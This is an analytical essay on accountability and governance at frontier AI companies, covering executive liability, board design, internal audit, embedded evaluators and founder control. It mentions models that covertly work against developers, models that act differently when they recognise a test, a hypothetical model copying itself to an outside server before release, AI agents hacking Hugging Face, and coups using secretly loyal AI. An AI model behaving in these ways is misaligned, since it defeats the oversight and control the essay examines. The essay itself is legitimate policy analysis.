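His second case concerned the financier Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender. On 8 October 2019 Barclays told the FCA, in a letter Staley had approved, that he and Epstein were not close. The letter also gave a misleading account of when they had last been in contact. In emails quoted by the FCA (2025), Staley had described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends.

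Staley left Barclays in November 2021, after seeing the regulators' preliminary conclusions. In May 2023 the FCA decided to fine him £1,812,000 and ban him from senior posts in finance, and he took the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. According to Fountain Court Chambers (2025), whose barristers acted for the FCA, the tribunal found that Staley knew the letter was inaccurate when he approved it and had recklessly misled the regulator. It upheld the ban in June 2025 but reduced the fine because Barclays had withheld deferred shares from him (The Irish Times' *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2025)). The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) imposed the ban and a fine of £1,107,306.92 on 23 July, nearly six years after the letter.

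The FCA had unusually good evidence, because Staley had approved a false letter and emails contradicted it. The regulator did not have to decide whether he had run the bank well. The investigation seems to have mattered more than the penalty, since he lost his job over it more than three years before the ban took effect.

### Few penalties and lighter rules

Cases like Staley's are rare. The FCA had opened 68 investigations under the regime since 2017 but issued final notices to only two people by 2024, according to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*. The FCA opened 12 investigations into senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in 2024. It closed 32 such cases over that period and took action in two, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2024).

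Low numbers could mean that the rules deter misconduct or that the FCA struggles to prove it. Most evidence about behaviour comes from the firms themselves. In a 2020 PRA evaluation, a large majority of surveyed firms reported a positive effect on how people behaved, and respondents to a later discussion paper generally agreed that the regime was meeting its objectives (FCA, 2025). Firms have some reason to give their regulator favourable answers, and nobody has compared them with similar firms outside the regime.

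The government and both regulators now want to halve the burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime Consultation Response* (2026) concluded that several legal requirements created paperwork without improving conduct. Some firms told the Treasury that the rules put off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. The FCA puts annual compliance costs at £434.5 million and expects its proposals to cut them by about 53%, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026).

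The April 2026 changes were modest; one gave firms more time to apply for approval of a temporary replacement. In October the regulators proposed abolishing the certification part of the regime, under which firms check the fitness of less senior staff every year. As National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) explains, firms could also fill some senior posts after their own checks and simply notify the regulator. Chief executives would still need approval, and chief operations officers would too, partly because of the risks from AI. The proposed changes depend on a bill before Parliament, and the regulators hope to introduce them in the second half of 2027.

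The government wants to deregulate, but it is keeping approval for the top jobs and personal responsibility for named parts of the business. This suggests that these two requirements are more valuable than the annual certificates. The chair of a bank's risk committee, the closest equivalent to Zico Kolter's role at OpenAI, would no longer need approval.

### Signing the accounts in America

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company listed in the United States to certify its quarterly and annual reports. They must state that the report contains no material falsehood, as far as they know, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly signs a false certification faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if they did so wilfully. The Act does not require anyone to approve executives beforehand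 or assess their character.

Even so, a signature does not prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial under this rule. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over the company's false accounts, but in 2005 a jury acquitted him.

The rule already applies to Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Satya Nadella, Elon Musk and, since Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei. If one of their companies told investors in such a report that it had not lost control of any model, and its chief executive knew this was false, he could be in serious trouble. But he can sign an accurate report about a reckless decision without breaking the rule. Sam Altman does not have to sign because OpenAI is not listed.

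### What AI laws require of individuals

The main laws on frontier AI place their duties on companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Neither state vets executives or separately penalizes the person whose decision led to a violation. Vetting is also not among the subjects covered by Illinois's law.

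The EU's AI Act also regulates the "provider" of a model, which is normally a company. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's voluntary code of practice is slightly closer to the British rules, because developers that sign its safety chapter promise to make particular people and committees responsible for serious risks. A regulator still cannot ban those people for doing the job badly.

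General criminal law applies to AI executives, but computer-crime laws mostly punish people who break into systems on purpose. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants, not Altman or any other executive.

### Proposals to make AI leaders personally liable

*Changing Banking for Good* criticised collective decisions, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes a similar criticism about AI. It says every organisation that builds or uses frontier systems should state publicly who can stop one, and which named person or body was responsible for the decision if a system goes ahead despite a serious warning and causes harm. OpenAI and Anthropic can already answer part of this because their policies name who makes the final internal decisions about a model's safety, but the companies can change those policies.

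Others want penalties. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building uncontrollable AI, argues that lawsuits take years and probably end in fines too small to matter to AI companies, so their executives should be personally liable as well. Giorgos Tsetis (2026), an entrepreneur writing in *Fortune*, wants AI executives who knowingly put the public at risk to face personal legal consequences. Ro Khanna, the congressman for part of Silicon Valley, called for "liability or criminal sanction" for anyone creating AI that does illegal things, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

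The most developed proposal is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced by 1 October 2026, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two main rules. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of the agents that attacked Hugging Face at the time, so it could hardly have denied knowing that they could hack, and the dispute would have been about whether its precautions were reasonable.

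Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop AI responsibly or face prison. But the rules MeriTalk describes apply to "operators" and "developers", so a prosecutor would probably still have to connect a particular executive to the failure.

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. It would instead make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove fault. This is better for compensating victims than making executives liable, because even a very rich executive could not pay for a catastrophe. But it does less to change a hired chief executive's incentives, since the shareholders pay.

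All of these penalties would come after the harm. Britain requires a regulator to approve a bank's chief executive in advance, but none of the proposals would do the same for AI companies.

### Whether the British rules would work for AI

A regulator could check an AI executive's record for fraud, past sanctions and conflicts of interest. Judging honesty would be harder. Given the conflicting evidence about Altman, careful regulators might have disagreed about whether to approve him, but they could at least have demanded the unpublished findings of WilmerHale's review of his dismissal. Competence is also difficult to test, because nobody has much experience controlling systems as capable as the ones these companies want to build.

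Specific duties would be easier to enforce. Under the British rules, a regulator can punish a manager for a firm's failure only if the firm broke a requirement, and AI law has few precise ones. Even the duty to report incidents is unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that this may be partly because the scope of the duty is uncertain. It would be unfair to ban an executive for failing to report something the law may not have covered.

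Some duties could be much clearer: telling regulators the truth, carrying out promised tests, and keeping monitoring systems on while testing dangerous abilities. If a statement of responsibilities had made one OpenAI executive answerable for test security, that person would have had a strong reason to ask about monitoring before the company resumed its cyber tests in July 2026.

The executive held accountable might not be the one with the most power. At TSB the PRA fined the technology chief but not the chief executive. Altman can designate someone else to make the final decision on a release, so a rule that punished only the person who signed could leave him unpunished. British law partly deals with this by giving the chief executive a statement of responsibilities too.

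A ban from office would not take away a controlling founder's shares. If a regulator barred Musk from running SpaceX, he could still use his Class B votes to choose most of the directors, who could appoint a chief executive he trusted. British regulators have some powers over owners as well as managers. The PRA now treats an owner who has significant influence over a firm's daily management as a senior manager, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*. Under older rules, anyone who wants to buy 10% or more of a bank needs the regulator's approval, and the regulator can restrict the votes of an unsuitable owner. Without similar powers, a fitness test for AI executives would affect hired managers such as Pichai much more than founders such as Zuckerberg.

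A government that wanted obedient companies could abuse these powers. Dean Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, supports criminal liability for AI executives but expects that Trump's Justice Department would use the threat of prosecution to extract a payoff. The power to approve executives could be even easier to abuse, because an official can delay an application without ever having to prove a case in court, as a prosecutor eventually must. If Anthropic had needed a new chief executive approved during its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, the administration could have held out for someone more willing to accept its terms. The Chinese state already has a similar veto over the choice of editor-in-chief at ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary.

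Britain limits this risk with deadlines and appeals. Regulators normally have three months to decide on an application, and the FCA (2026) reported meeting this deadline in 99.7% of cases. A rejected candidate can go to the tribunal, as Staley did over his ban. But appeals offer limited protection. HM Treasury acknowledges that the formal notices regulators must issue when they impose conditions on an approval can carry a stigma, and a company in a hurry may withdraw a candidate rather than fight in public.

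For American AI developers, it would be safer to let companies choose their own executives and have a court ban any executive proved to have lied about safety. Requiring executives to sign a safety certificate, modelled on the one for financial accounts, would give the court a specific statement to judge. A ban would come too late to stop the first dangerous release, but the government would have to prove its case before it could remove anyone.

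## Proposals for dividing authority over frontier AI companies

Many reformers would rather prevent executives from making the most dangerous decisions alone than punish them afterwards. One reason is the risk of a coup. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a leader could seize a government without persuading thousands of people to help if he had sole use of AI that surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, or an army of machines loyal only to him. He might also make AI systems secretly loyal to him in a way that others would struggle to detect.

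*AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of a paper by Davidson and colleagues, lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to attempt a coup, so moving a decision from a chief executive to a government may only change who can abuse it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want to spread power more widely. They propose that AI projects share their best systems with several other parties and check those systems for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies.

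### Appointing the overseers

In 2023 Jonas Schuett, who studies how AI companies manage risk, wrote *How to design an AI ethics board* with Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier. They listed five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. Google's short-lived 2019 council had outside members but could only advise.

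Who fills a board's seats matters much more if its decisions are binding. Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board they supervise. Congress tried another method in 1962 when it created Comsat, a private satellite company. The President appointed three of its fifteen directors with the Senate's consent, and shareholders elected the rest. Three directors cannot block much alone, but they see the board's papers and do not owe their seats to management. But a President could appoint loyalists and use them to get favours from the company.

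Employees could also elect directors. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, a 2018 bill that did not pass, would have let employees choose at least 40% of the board at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. An AI researcher on the board is more likely than a retired politician to notice that a test result is missing from a report. But employees often own shares, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff supported the chief executive in 2023.

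Long, staggered terms make a board harder to take over. The Federal Reserve has seven governors with 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years. If nobody left early, a President would need at least six years to make the four appointments that form a majority. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so the other trustees can drop a dissenter quickly. With 14-year terms, however, an AI company could be stuck for a long time with a trustee who no longer understands the technology.

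### Requiring several approvals

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own unreleased models, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next system, and the executive eventually uses it to gain power. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but this executive wouldn't need to release anything. Joint approval would therefore also have to cover large training runs, internal use, and changes to the instructions on what a model should refuse and whom it should obey.

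One person can change those instructions easily. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions, began publishing them, and promised that employees could no longer alter them without a review. Users noticed this change because its effects were so strange, but they might have missed a subtler one, such as an instruction to be slightly kinder about the company's owner.

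Adding approvals prevents some bad decisions but also blocks good ones. Suppose that each approver misses a dangerous project 30% of the time and wrongly rejects a safe one 10% of the time. Three approvers who judge independently would perform as follows:

| Rule | Dangerous projects that go ahead | Safe projects that the approvers block |
|---|---|---|
| One approver decides | 30% | 10% |
| Two of three must agree | 21.6% | 2.8% |
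| All three must agree | 2.7% | 27.1% |

Unanimity makes sense for irreversible decisions, while a majority is probably better for routine ones. These figures hold only if the approvers make different mistakes. If all three rely on the same executive's report, they will tend to miss the same problem, and requiring their approval will delay the company while adding little safety.

### Internal audit and state law

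*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) suggests a way for directors to get information that managers have not filtered. It starts from the standard three-lines-of-defence model, in which operating managers handle risks in their daily work, specialist risk and compliance staff support and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether these arrangements work and report to the board. At an AI developer, the auditors could check that required tests took place, monitoring was switched on, and the results shown to directors matched the original records.

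Schuett acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors are useful only if they can recognise bad practice. A board can reduce the risk of capture by choosing the head of the audit team and setting that person's pay itself. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors, though mainly with financial risks in mind. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, has no such rule.

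A company could hire its own auditors, use an outside firm or combine the two. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats the choice as a trade-off between independence and protecting secrets. The paper also discusses how often to audit, since frequent audits slow the work down and the findings of infrequent ones go out of date. An annual audit could miss a model that the company trained and released between audits.

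California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require an audit. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share those reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

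Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that his institute, AVERI, launched in January 2026 with this framework, which has 47 co-authors. The lowest level is an audit over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The higher levels would cost more and require the company to reveal more of its secrets.

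### What the pledges on embedded evaluators have produced

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer but belongs to another organisation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, including whether its monitoring covers every use. In addition, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

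On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators at Anthropic the kind of access that employees have, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. By late November the pledges had mostly produced agreements about future work. OpenAI announced four on 16 November, the day California sued it. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more detail on its own:

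| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; restricted conversations with staff |
| METR | Harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
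| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

This is much less than Altman promised. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

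Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

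Some of the terms are still valuable. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, and its complete findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, where it can also raise disputes over access. Zico Kolter and the rest of the committee will therefore get some evidence that has not come through OpenAI's executives, though the company still decides what Transluce sees.

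Lack of time may limit evaluators as much as secrecy does. The outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The science of testing is also weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the setting of the test.

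Anthropic has offered METR broader access, under which six METR employees will see about as much as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, apart from user data, legal material and details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot forbid METR from publishing but can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

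Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator is harder to defend. Anthropic pays the consulting firm for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. An evaluator that hopes to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie.

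A METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, gives some idea of what outsiders can learn. METR began the work before the pledges and received about 11 weeks of internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic removed many of the details. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable argument for withholding the details from the public, but not from Anthropic's directors and trustees.

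OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for a security flaw that hackers could exploit. It would be much harder to justify for a finding that managers had ignored a warning, and an agreement could treat the two differently.

### Fixing the rules in advance

A company can accept any of these checks and later repeal it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, applies to OpenAI and Anthropic Hart and Zingales's idea of amoral drift, in which a company can drift from its social purpose even if most of its shareholders care about that purpose.

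Suppose a company is worth $100 a share if it is careful and $110 if it is careless, and that carelessness does $30 of harm per share to other people. A shareholder who counts harm to others at half its value would vote against carelessness, because the $15 of harm outweighs the $10 gain. Then a bidder who plans to be careless offers $105 a share. The shareholder owns too little to affect whether the bid succeeds, so refusing costs $5 a share and prevents nothing. If all the shareholders reason this way, they all sell.

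Voting rights that nobody can sell for profit, such as those of Anthropic's Trust, prevent this kind of takeover. Entrenched charter terms go further by requiring a very large majority, or an outside body's consent, to change a particular rule. But entrenchment also makes mistakes hard to correct, and nobody has enough experience with AI companies to be sure of writing the right rules now.

Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files in June 2025, while OpenAI was still negotiating its restructuring. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) warned that the restructuring would weaken OpenAI's legal obligations. The Files, as quoted in NASCUS's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI*, ask AI companies to meet "exceptionally high standards".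 Such standards would need to be in a document that the company cannot quietly amend, and someone would need to be able to enforce them.

Sunset clauses, unlike entrenchment, make a power expire. In 2017 Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel proposed that founders' extra votes end after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders agreed to extend them. At Meta, such a clause would transfer power to investors who have shown little interest in supervising its AI. At Anthropic, the Trust would remain and could still elect most of the board.

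Notice periods are much less burdensome. OpenAI gives California 21 days' notice before certain changes, so the attorney general has time to go to court. Anthropic's trustees also get notice of some major actions. Public notice would help too, because employees and journalists could point out problems with a proposed change before it took effect.

### Government stakes and multinational projects

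The U.S. government has recently used two kinds of shareholding outside frontier AI. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat, and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two months earlier it had received a golden share in U.S. Steel that lets the President veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A stake like the one in Intel would do little to restrain an AI company's leaders. A veto over releases could stop a dangerous model, but a President could also block a safe one until the company gave him something he wanted.

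If several governments jointly owned the project building frontier AI, it would be harder for any single company or country to control the technology. In 2025 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a model for governing AGI. Countries received votes in proportion to their investment in Intelsat, and the United States initially held 61% through Comsat. A partner with that share of the votes might still dominate an AI consortium.

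A multinational project would also need secure computing and agreement on who could use the results. If it replaced the separate companies, there would be no competitors who might notice that something was wrong or build a defence. Relying on a single project would also conflict with Davidson and colleagues' advice to buy critical systems from several independent providers. Governments could reduce this conflict by letting other developers continue, but they would then have less control over the race between developers.

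### Three invented situations

These designs guard against different people, so a company that adopts only one of them may be badly exposed. The table compares how six of them would cope with a dishonest chief executive, impatient investors and ambitious overseers:

| Design | Chief executive hides a dangerous result | Investors press for release | Overseers seek control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside bodies appoint the directors | Fails unless someone tells the directors | Holds while the money lasts | Helps, but slowly |
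| Several approvals for a release | Fails if all approvers read the same report | Holds while the money lasts | Gives the overseers a weapon |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | Holds if auditors see the original records in time | Cannot stop the release | Fails if the overseers control the board |
| Embedded evaluators | May hold, depending on their access | Can warn the public | Helps only if they may examine the overseers |
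| Entrenched charter terms | Little effect | Protect the directors' votes | Make removal harder |
| Government veto | Fails unless someone tells the government | Depends on the government's aims | Depends on the government's aims |

If a new model tried to copy itself to an outside server during a test three weeks before release, the chief executive could tell the two researchers who saw it that the test was faulty, and leave the incident out of his report to the board. Even directors with every legal power would probably approve the release, because they would know of no reason to object.

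An internal auditor who compared the report with the test records could catch the omission, but only if the audit took place within those three weeks. Embedded evaluators might hear about it from the researchers, but Apollo Research's terms require evaluators to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on the approved list. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm the result, Apollo Research could report the refusal, though perhaps long after the release. California's quarterly reports to directors could also come too late. The researchers would need a confidential way to reach the safety committee the same day.

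In another hypothetical case, the chief executive is honest and the whole board knows about the test, but the company has enough cash for only five months, and its largest investor will provide more only if the model goes on sale this quarter. Designs that give directors information no longer help much. Rules that prevent the investor from replacing the directors, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, do help, as does requiring somebody independent to approve the release.

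Even then the directors may give in when the money runs low. A cash reserve or a choice of investors would strengthen their position. A founder with most of the votes could also resist the investor. This is an argument against a sunset clause at a company with no other independent overseer, because once the founder's extra votes expired, investors could elect directors who favoured the release.

The overseers might also abuse their power. For example, a company might have seven trustees who choose most of its directors, must approve every release and any change to the charter, and elect their own successors. Four of them could refuse to approve anything until the company hires their candidate as chief executive and gives a friendly ministry early access to its best model.

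Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School have a milder version of this worry. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) describes their comparison of the two AI companies with Ben & Jerry's, whose former owner, Unilever, had agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. After Ben & Jerry's said in 2021 that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, and the independent board sued Unilever. Fried and Reiter worry mainly about investors, who supply the money but cannot overrule such guardians. With very capable AI, the public would have at least as much reason to worry.

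Almost everything that protected the company from its investors would now protect the four trustees. Internal auditors would report to directors the trustees had chosen, and founders with a voting share like Anthropic's could not remove those directors. Outside appointment with staggered terms would eventually change the majority, and a court or attorney general might remove trustees who had clearly abused their position, but either could take years.

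If one body can block a decision, choose its own members and refuse any change to its powers, nobody can override its veto. Anthropic's Trust has some of these features, although its influence over releases is mostly indirect. Critics saw the possible supermajority override as the Trust's great weakness. It would be useful against trustees like these four, but dangerous if investors, or the founders and their employees, could use it to force a release.

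A temporary veto might be a better compromise. Since 1949 Britain's House of Lords has been able to delay most bills for about a year but not to stop them. Trustees could similarly block a release for 90 days, but only a separate panel, whose members they did not choose, could extend the ban. The panel would need its own technical experts, and the trustees would have to give it their evidence early enough for it to decide within the 90 days. If it had not decided by then, an ordinary product could go on sale. A model that anyone could download should stay blocked until the panel decided, because the company could not take it back once released.

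## Whether to trust well-intentioned leaders or bind them

Audits, vetoes and outside trustees all restrict a company's leaders to some degree. This can make the company more dangerous if the leaders are careful and the people checking them are not. Some people therefore want founders to stay free to act on their own judgment, while others want firm limits on them however good their intentions are. Other critics object to both because neither gives the public a say.

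### The case for leaving founders free

Anthropic's claim that its founders are "distinctly equipped" to be stewards of its mission is strongest on technical matters. The founders have built frontier models for years, so they can probably judge a strange test result faster than a director who hears about it at the next board meeting, and they can act on it the same day. With most of the votes, they can also turn down profitable business that investors would want them to take.

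The Straits Times gives two examples of such restraint. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with particularly strong cybersecurity abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators to keep its computing power for research and safety. Limiting Mythos Preview is better evidence because the company held back a finished product it could have sold more widely, while skipping image generators also suits a business that sells mainly to programmers and companies.

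Dario Amodei also refused to let the US government use Anthropic's models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to a Japanese summary of his remarks, Head Topics' *AnthropicCEOアモデイ氏、Axios報道の否定とAI自由意志論争の真相* (2026), he said in November 2026 that he had been willing to risk the company's future over this and that no other AI company had done the same. But he refused months before the founders received their majority of the votes, so the episode is better evidence of what a stubborn chief executive can do than of whether he needs that majority.

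Supporters of discretion can also cite competition. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said its staff understand the risks but want to get there first because they believe no rival would act as responsibly (quoted in Fortune, 2026). If they are right, binding Anthropic would mostly help less careful companies. Coxon disagreed and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

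The trouble with this argument is that several companies can believe it at once. OpenAI's founders wanted to stop Demis Hassabis from controlling AGI, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over its approach to safety, and Elon Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI. Each group distrusted the well-meaning leaders before it, so four laboratories ended up competing instead of one.

Anthropic's founders do not claim that they can do without any check. When the company announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it wrote that it had been working on the idea since its founding.

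### The 2017 emails

OpenAI's founders made one of the clearest arguments for binding leaders. In the summer of 2017 they agreed they needed a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars. Musk then demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and to be chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024).

On 20 September Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied to Musk in an email headed "Honest Thoughts", saying that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). Musk had said he did not want to control AGI in the end. They did not accuse him of lying, but they feared he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary" once the company made real progress (Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He had already insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was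 in charge, though he also said he hated the job.

Musk told his colleagues that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought a company close to AGI would matter much more than any individual. So far Musk has been partly right, since OpenAI's staff reversed Altman's dismissal in 2023 by threatening to leave. But AI may weaken that threat. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Claude accounted for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. A company whose models write most of its code needs its programmers less, though it still needs people to decide what to build and to check the results.

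Sutskever and Brockman also had doubts about Altman. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, they wrote in an email that they had not been able to fully trust his judgements during the negotiations, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They rejected Musk's terms, and Altman later became chief executive despite their doubts. Six years after the email, Sutskever voted to dismiss him.

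OpenAI had a reason to publish this material because Musk was suing it. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI added that Musk wanted full control because he had suffered from not having it before, and that he surprised his colleagues by talking about his children controlling AGI. That is one side's memory of a private conversation. The emails are stronger evidence because they were written before the lawsuit, though both men who wrote them would have lost influence under Musk's plan.

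Brockman's private notes from that November may be the most revealing. He considered telling Musk that he and Sutskever were committed to the nonprofit, but decided that they couldn't. If they started a for-profit company three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie". He was trying to be honest, but could not vouch for his own intentions three months ahead.

### The case for binding checks

Outsiders have even less chance of knowing what a leader intends. They can look at the company's conduct, but a leader who wants more power and one who wants more safety may both behave well while they still need investors and staff. Former employees could help, if they are free to talk. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical forum post that relies partly on former employees, claims that Anthropic's severance agreements once contained concealed clauses against criticising the company,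 and that Anthropic backed down only after people attacked OpenAI for a similar practice.

Intentions can also change under pressure. Anthropic's founders may have sincerely meant their 2023 safety policy, but the company dropped its pledge to pause after the AI race became closer. An enforceable rule would have required them to persuade somebody else before dropping the pledge.

A leader's successors may have different aims. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's filing provides for successors to its seven founders as well as for the founders, so an investor who trusts the founders may one day depend on people who were unknown when the company listed.

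Control of a frontier developer also attracts people who want money, fame and influence over governments, and those who talk most convincingly about safety may find it easiest to recruit researchers. Any particular leader may be sincere, but sincerity is hard to distinguish from skill at appearing sincere, so a system that relies on it will sometimes choose the wrong leaders.

### What leaders have said about their own power

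Altman accepted much of this in June 2023. "No one person should be trusted here," he told a Bloomberg conference, adding that he had no supervoting shares and that the board's ability to fire him was important. The board fired him five months later, but he returned within days. In a March 2024 podcast with Lex Fridman, he conceded that many people would say the board's legal power had not worked in practice, and called this its own kind of governance failure. He still said he did not want supervoting control.

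Musk told investors in October 2025 that he wanted enough votes at Tesla to have a strong influence over its robots, but not so many that he couldn't be fired if he went "insane". He accepted no such limit at SpaceX, although the danger he described applies at least as much to a company that trains frontier models.

Mark Zuckerberg has been franker about the advantages of control, telling employees in a 2019 recording leaked to The Verge that without it he would have been fired several times. In 2006 he turned down Yahoo's offer of about $1 billion for Facebook, though several colleagues and investors wanted to sell, and shareholders who stayed became much richer. But the same voting control later let him ignore investors who were worried about children's safety.

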